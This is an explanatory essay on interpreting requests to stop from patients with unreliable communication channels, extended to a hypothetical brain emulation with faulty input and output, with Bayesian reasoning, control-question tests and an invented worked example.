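Suppose a man's directive makes his doctors 90% sure he would want ventilation to stop. He then signals "continue" through a channel that is right 86.6% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he wants to stop falls to 58%. If the doctors switched off the ventilator at that point, there would be a 42% chance they were killing a man who wanted to live. A second, independent "continue" would reduce the probability that he wants to stop to 18%.

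If doctors applied this rule to a broken channel, they might treat each random "continue" as a change of mind and never follow the directive. They should therefore count a signal only if the patient also answers control questions correctly through the channel in the same session, and otherwise treat the result as no answer.

Doctors should not use an old directive requesting every treatment to dismiss a patient's repeated "stop". The patient may have changed their mind after years of pain. Doctors should investigate promptly and set a date for a decision, because a patient who has to keep proving the same wish may lose the ability to express it before anyone acts.

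## What carries over to a brain emulation with faulty input and output

A brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how someone might build one by scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. In their terms, a simulation only has to reproduce the outward results, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes that lead to them. A chatbot trained on someone's letters might sound like that person, but it would not be an emulation because it would not reproduce the processes in their brain.

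If an emulation could barely communicate and seemed to be asking to be stopped, the people running it would face some of the same questions as the doctors of a locked-in patient.

### How far the work has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most advanced claims concern fruit flies. According to Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026), the company Eon Systems copied a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and later linked the model to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and found food. These are the company's own claims, and they do not include transferring the fly's experience to a computer. Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) adds that the map of a fly's brain shows which neurons connect but not how signals travel between them, so researchers have to fill in a lot by hand.

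The main obstacle to brain emulation is a lack of data, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, and a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. According to The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, researchers have mapped only about one cubic millimetre of human cortex in full detail, less than a millionth of the brain's volume.

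The report's lead author writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades, but not within a few years. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades, but it describes the same report, so it hardly counts as a second forecast. A newer project at Stanford aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data to train it, and questions remain about its feasibility. A model trained to reproduce brain data would not necessarily emulate any particular person.

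### How an emulation could be locked in

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a design in which separate programs simulate the brain, the body and the surroundings. The body program turns the brain's commands into movements and sends sensations back. A serious fault in the body program could leave a working mind with no way to act.

Sandberg and Bostrom note that some of what people learn about controlling their bodies is stored in the spinal cord, so a scan of the brain alone would miss it. The emulated brain might adapt to a generic spinal cord, but this could take months of subjective time, and until then the simulated body would be "essentially paralysed". They also cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. An emulation with faulty input or output could therefore start with a sound mind and develop similar problems.

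The workshop behind the 2008 roadmap left ethics aside, but Sandberg took it up in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his main proposal, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain and treat it accordingly. He foresees emulation "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure, whom nobody may switch off because it would be wrong to do the same to a person. According to Gizmodo, he has also warned that some emulations may be unable to express their wishes, and asked whether people should then end or store them.

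No human brain emulation exists to study, so any method for reading an emulation's wishes has to be inferred from work with patients. The following invented example is one such inference. Neither Sandberg nor Bostrom proposed the tests in it.

### An apparent request to stop

Suppose a woman agreed to have her brain scanned after her death, and a team is now running the emulation. Speech reaches it through a model of the auditory nerve. Its simulated body does not move, so a decoder monitors the part of the emulated brain that controls the hands. An attempt to move the left hand counts as "yes" and an attempt to move the right hand as "no", and the decoder must output one or the other after every question. The team asks "Do you want us to stop?" five times, and the output is "yes" each time.

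If the decoder outputs "yes" when the team asks an emulation whether it wants to be shut down, the emulation may want that. But the decoder may be biased towards "yes", the question may have arrived garbled, or the emulation may want something else to stop. The team needs to test each possibility before it acts on the answer.

### Testing the input

The team controls everything the emulation hears, so it can first record what the decoder outputs when no question is sent. If the decoder outputs "yes" in 18 of 20 such trials, five "yes" answers in a row to a real question mean very little, since a decoder with that bias would produce them 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it outputs "yes" and "no" ten times each, chance would produce five "yes" answers in a row only 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

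Next, the team asks 20 control questions about the woman's life, half of which have "no" as the right answer. Suppose 17 answers are right. Guessing would produce a score that high in only 0.1% of tests. A score of three or lower would be just as unlikely by chance, and would suggest that the channel works but somebody has swapped the labels for "yes" and "no".

Some control questions should be as long and complicated as the real one, because an emulation that answers short questions correctly may still not receive longer ones in full. For example, if a fault cuts off all speech after two seconds, the emulation will hear all of "Was your name Maria?" but miss the end of "Do you want us to shut down the emulation for good?"

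The team also needs questions whose answers it does not know. The engineers may have trained the decoder on records of the woman's life, in which case the right answers could come from the decoder. To rule this out, a separate computer can play the emulation one of two words, chosen at random, and keep the choice secret until the team has asked which word it was. This follows the same principle as the message-passing tests that exposed facilitated communication. It also helps to separate a bad channel from a bad memory:

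| Questions about the past | Secret words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The channel works, at least for simple facts |
| Wrong | Right | The channel works, but old memories are missing or damaged |
| Right | Wrong | The decoder may be supplying the facts, or the emulation cannot form new memories |
| Wrong | Wrong | The channel or the mind has failed, and these tests cannot tell which |

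Suppose that the emulation also passes the test with the secret words.

### Testing the output

The team now asks the reverse question, "Do you want us to keep the emulation running?" The output is again "yes", which seems to contradict the earlier answers. The decoder is probably not stuck on "yes", because it output "no" for most of the control questions whose correct answer was "no". The emulation may therefore have understood "stop" differently from the team.

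The team should also add a "no answer" category, as it would for a patient, and wait long enough for the emulation to reply. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run more slowly than real brains if computing power is scarce. At a hundredth of normal speed, an answer that takes a patient 36 seconds would take an hour. A team that gave up after ten minutes would record silence from an emulation that was still answering. Silence would not mean that the emulation had either refused or agreed to continue.

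Asking again is easier with an emulation than with a patient, but it can be even more misleading. The team could ask a question, restore the emulation's saved state and ask again, or it could ask 100 copies at once. If the software always produces the same output from the same starting point, 100 "yes" answers provide no more evidence than one. Random noise would make the copies differ, but they would still share the same scanning errors, faulty input and decoder. If each copy can suffer, running many of them could also multiply the harm.

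As with a patient, the team can find an error that all the copies share only by changing the question or the equipment. For example, another group could build a second decoder that reads a different part of the emulated brain. Agreement between the two decoders would be stronger evidence than agreement between 100 copies that all use the same decoder.

### Finding out what "stop" means

Someone being questioned through a bad connection might want several things to stop. The team can offer these one at a time:

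- turn off the sound
- end this session
- pause the emulation and save its state
- shut it down for good and delete every copy.

The emulation answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the others. The engineers check the input, find that it has been playing a loud hum whenever it is switched on, and repair it. On later days, the emulation answers "no" when asked whether it wants to be shut down and "yes" when asked whether it wants to keep running. The original "yes" was real, but the team had misunderstood it.

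If the emulation had still asked the team to shut it down after the repair, in both wordings and on several days, the team would have had good evidence of a real wish. It should then trust the channel as much as it would have if the answer had been "keep running". Even a consistent answer would not show whether the emulation understood the decision and could weigh it, which doctors also assess in patients.

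A list of options works only if the team has included what the emulation wants to say. The emulation could spell out anything else, using five yes/no choices per character. "Stop the noise" has 14 characters, including spaces, and would take 70 choices. If the channel is right 85% of the time, only 44% of characters would be correct on the first attempt (0.85⁵), so each choice would need repeating. Spelling is slow, but the completely locked-in man's request for socks showed that a few unprompted words can reveal much more than a series of answers.

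### Eloquent output and outsiders' guesses

The engineers might attach a language model to make the emulation's output easier to read. The model could then turn a "yes" signal into "I am in pain and I beg you to turn me off." A two-choice signal carries at most one bit, so the model would have supplied nearly everything in that sentence, including the mention of pain. The engineers can test this by feeding the software random signals. If these produce equally moving sentences, the wording is no evidence of what the emulation wants.

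A simulated body can mislead people in the same way. Its software turns simple commands into smooth movements, so people watching a virtual fly groom itself convincingly cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from the model of its brain. If a virtual face looked distressed, the team would have to find out what produced the expression.

The team's own expectations are also poor evidence of how an emulation feels. Some people will assume that life inside a computer must be unbearable, and others that a mind free of hunger and illness must be content. Even partners who live with locked-in patients often misjudge how those patients feel, and nobody has lived with an emulation.

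The team also has no survey to supply a starting probability for the Bayes calculation. The best starting point would be any wishes the woman may have written down in case the emulation went wrong. Clear answers from a working channel would override those wishes, as they would a patient's advance directive.

### Looking inside the emulation

The team would have a great advantage over doctors because it could record the activity of every emulated neuron. The roadmap's design includes software that collects such diagnostic information. If the decoder reported nothing, the team could trace a question from the auditory nerve onwards and see how far it got. It might find that the emulation had tried to move its left hand but the decoder had missed it. The carers of the Dutch woman with the click implant had no such record when they began to doubt whether she had meant to call them.

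An attempt to move a hand is much easier to recognise than a wish to die. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that researchers could know every part of a brain and how the parts interact without learning how the brain produces consciousness or intelligence. Researchers could therefore have a complete record of an emulation's activity and still not know which part, if any, was a wish to stop.

To learn what a pattern means, researchers need examples whose meaning they already know. Patients can often provide these through a second channel, such as their eyes, but an emulation might never have had a working body or any other reliable channel. The woman whose brain was scanned could not provide them either, because she would have died before the emulation existed, since the most detailed scanning methods generally require preserved tissue.

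Recordings made during her lifetime would be a partial substitute. If she had answered known questions while researchers recorded her brain, the team could check whether the emulation responded to the same questions with similar activity. But these recordings would probably cover only a small fraction of her neurons. The team could instead train the decoder on the emulation's responses to control questions, but this assumes that the emulation knows the answers. If the scan had damaged its memory of her name, it might try to answer "no" to the right name, and the decoder would learn to read that "no" as "yes".

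### When the mind may be damaged too

People with classical locked-in syndrome usually have largely intact minds but can barely communicate, so a better channel can restore conversation. An early emulation could have a damaged mind as well as faulty input and output. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's concern that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have to care for. The two patients with late-stage ALS whose brains had shrunk might be a closer comparison than Bauby, because their doctors could not be sure whether the interface's failure meant that the patients' minds had failed too.

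Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* that reproducing all the functions of a human brain means also reproducing its capacity for mental disorder. Even a perfect emulation's request to stop might therefore come from a treatable depression, as a patient's might.

The team cannot dismiss a request to stop just because it traces the request to a software fault. A stroke can cause depression, and the patient's misery is still real. A better test is whether the request persists after the team repairs the fault. But engineers can change an emulated brain far more directly than doctors can treat a patient, and they could keep adjusting it until it no longer asked to stop. This might remove the wish, or only the ability to express it. The engineers should therefore repair only faults they can identify without treating the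 answer they dislike as evidence.

Correct answers to the control questions are also weaker evidence of consciousness in an emulation than in a patient. When a man diagnosed as vegetative answers correctly in a scanner, few people doubt that he is conscious, because other humans who can do this are. Sandberg and Bostrom list emulating an individual's memories and behaviour separately from emulating conscious experience, and they do not examine how to establish that an emulation is conscious. An emulation could answer every question correctly and people could still disagree about whether it felt anything. Sandberg advises assuming that it might, which is a sensible precaution but does not show whether it does.

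The French and Polish surveys are not evidence of how an emulation would feel, because the patients in them had living bodies and many had close relationships. Doctors can tell a newly paralysed patient how others have fared, but nobody could tell an emulation how others like it have fared, or use the surveys as a reason to make it wait. The unhappy patients in the surveys also don't show that an emulation would be miserable.

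### Two ways to misread the request

If the team ignores a real request, it may keep a mind running in misery with no means of protest. That misery could last longer than any human illness, because software need not age, and a fast computer could fit years of experience into a much shorter time. But if the team obeys a false request and deletes every copy, it may destroy someone who wanted to live and was asking for quiet.

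The tests need not take long. The example involves 20 silences, 20 control questions, 20 secret words, and six questions about stopping on each of three days, for a total of 78 trials. At 36 seconds each, they would take about 47 minutes as the emulation experiences time. If the emulation ran at a hundredth of normal speed, the team would need just over three days. Hardly any emergency would therefore justify skipping the tests, and the team has no excuse for letting them take months.

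Unlike a patient, an emulation might be paused while the team examines the evidence. The team could save its state after each session and run it again only when the next test was ready, so that if it really was asking to be shut down, it would not suffer longer while engineers argued about the results. A pause is safe only if the saved copy is sound and someone will return to it. If nobody does, the team has in effect shut the emulation down without knowing whether it wanted that. Even if it did, the pause would not fully respect its wish to be shut down for good, because it could be restarted at any time.

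If the tests fail, the team should record that it could not read the request. Recording a "no" would attribute to the emulation an answer it never gave, and might discourage the next team from repairing the channel and asking again.
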